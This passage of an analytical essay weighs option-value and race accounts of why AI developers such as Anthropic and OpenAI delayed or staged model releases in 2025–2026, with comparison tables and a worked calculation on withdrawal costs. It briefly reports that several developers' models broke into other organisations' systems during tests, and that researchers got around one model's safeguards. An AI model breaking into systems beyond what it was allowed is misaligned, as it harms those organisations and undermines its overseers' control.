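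Withholding a model is weak evidence of restraint, because a company in a race might also keep its best model private, use it for research and deny its rivals the chance to learn from it. Anthropic has itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Of its four measures, only the 14-day wait directly limits such internal use across future models.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes proposals, which some employees are considering as a compromise, to offer parts of these models' abilities through business, scientific and mathematical products. A company might, for example, sell a service that checks proofs, without letting customers use the underlying model for other tasks. This would stage the release by capability and bring in some revenue while the larger doubts remained.

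### Four decisions compared

Mythos Preview and the GPT-4o rollback provide little evidence for choosing between the accounts, because both accounts predict what the developers did. Anthropic had a dangerous model in Mythos Preview and a lead over its rivals. OpenAI had clear evidence of a fault in GPT-4o and could return to an older version without losing its customers.

| Decision | Support for option value | Support for race models | Other possible causes |
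|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Use revealed the fault within days | An older version was ready as a substitute | Public complaints |
| Limited access to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Attackers could keep what they found | Anthropic had a lead | High computing costs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | Internal tests found a fault | Other new models were on sale | Public incidents, an unattractive product |
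| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Nobody can recall stolen weights | Fable 5.2 was on sale | Government pressure, the listing, public incidents |

Race models can explain every case in the table. If a lead, a substitute or a shared commitment is enough to explain a delay, and a developer nearly always has one of them, these cases are weak evidence against the race account. A harder test would be a developer with no recent product holding back a profitable model while its rivals sold similar ones.

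The choice of cases also favours the option-value account. Companies announce their delays, but a company that cuts its tests from six weeks to two because a rival has launched is unlikely to say so. A list of well-documented decisions will therefore make the industry look more cautious than it is.

### What else could have caused the delays

Government pressure is especially hard to separate from Anthropic's own judgement. In June, the US government forced Fable 5 offline after researchers found a way around its safeguards. thezvi's *AI #173* reports that officials wanted Anthropic to fix this before the model returned, and argues that no complete fix is possible, because a model that can repair a flaw also reveals where it is. That experience gives Anthropic a commercial reason to improve its misuse classifiers before the next release, whatever it thinks of the danger.

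The political situation had changed too. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic announced its pause less than a month after congressional elections in which many voters had turned against AI companies. The Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a priority in the new Congress. Anthropic may have hoped that voluntary measures would give it more influence over the law.

A company without enough chips to serve everyone has to restrict access even if its model is harmless, so a computing shortage can look like caution. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, it also said that the model was very expensive to run and that it wanted to make the model more efficient before any general release. A shortage could also explain a delayed training run, though Anthropic has not given this as a reason.

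Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November could have made the pause either harder or easier. New shareholders want products, but a company that has just raised about $81 billion can afford to wait for some of its revenue. The prospectus shows that Anthropic had decided before the listing to delay the training run, so the listing may explain the timing and tone of the November announcement better than it explains the decision itself. The share price rose that day, but for too many possible reasons to show what investors thought of the pause.

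Public incidents bear on both accounts. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU. Each incident gave developers information about how models behave, which is a reason for delay under option value, and gave customers, politicians and employees a reason to demand caution. On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, as Nolan reports.

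Anthropic's decision in January may provide better evidence if OpenAI and Google have released much stronger models by then. If Anthropic extends its delay because of a failed security test whose results are published, that would support the option-value account. If it starts training and resumes general releases with the same classifiers, that would support the race-model account. An extension without any published result would not help outsiders tell which account is right.

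### How the two accounts combine

Option value determines how much a developer would gain from staging a release if it had no rivals, and the game determines whether that gain remains when the developer has competitors. Both calculations include the withdrawal cost, K.

In the earlier example, staging is better than full release by 0.19K − 32, as long as K is below 500. With a rival, a developer stages only if this advantage is greater than the first-mover gain, *g*. The withdrawal cost must therefore exceed (*g* + 32) / 0.19:

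| First-mover gain, *g* | Developers stage if K is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 168 |
| 20 | 274 |
| 40 | 379 |
| 60 | 484 |
| 70 | No value is high enough |

The last row follows because a developer with a K above 500 would leave even a harmful model on the market. Raising K further therefore makes no difference, and the advantage of staging never rises above 63.

A small reduction in K can leave both developers worse off. Suppose *g* is 40 and K is 400. Both developers stage their releases, and each gets 28 − 0.01 × 400 = 24. If better contracts reduce K to 300, both release fully and each gets 60 − 0.2 × 300 = 0. If K falls to 100, both still release fully, but each gets 40 because they lose much less by withdrawing a harmful model. Policies that make withdrawal easier are therefore safest if they reduce K a great deal, or if something else keeps developers staging their releases.

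Competition also makes the option to withdraw a model less valuable. As in the earlier example, the highest K that a developer should accept falls to 200 if half of the use would move to an equally harmful rival. With K at 300, the developer therefore leaves a harmful model up, and the value of full release falls from 0 to −40. The value of a trial on a tenth of users falls only from 25 to 23, because few people have the model when the developer discovers the harm.

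The advantage of staging has therefore risen from 25 to 63. Competition makes it more important to find a fault before full release, because a developer with rivals is less likely to withdraw the model afterwards. But competition also creates the reward, *g*, that tempts the developer to skip the trial.
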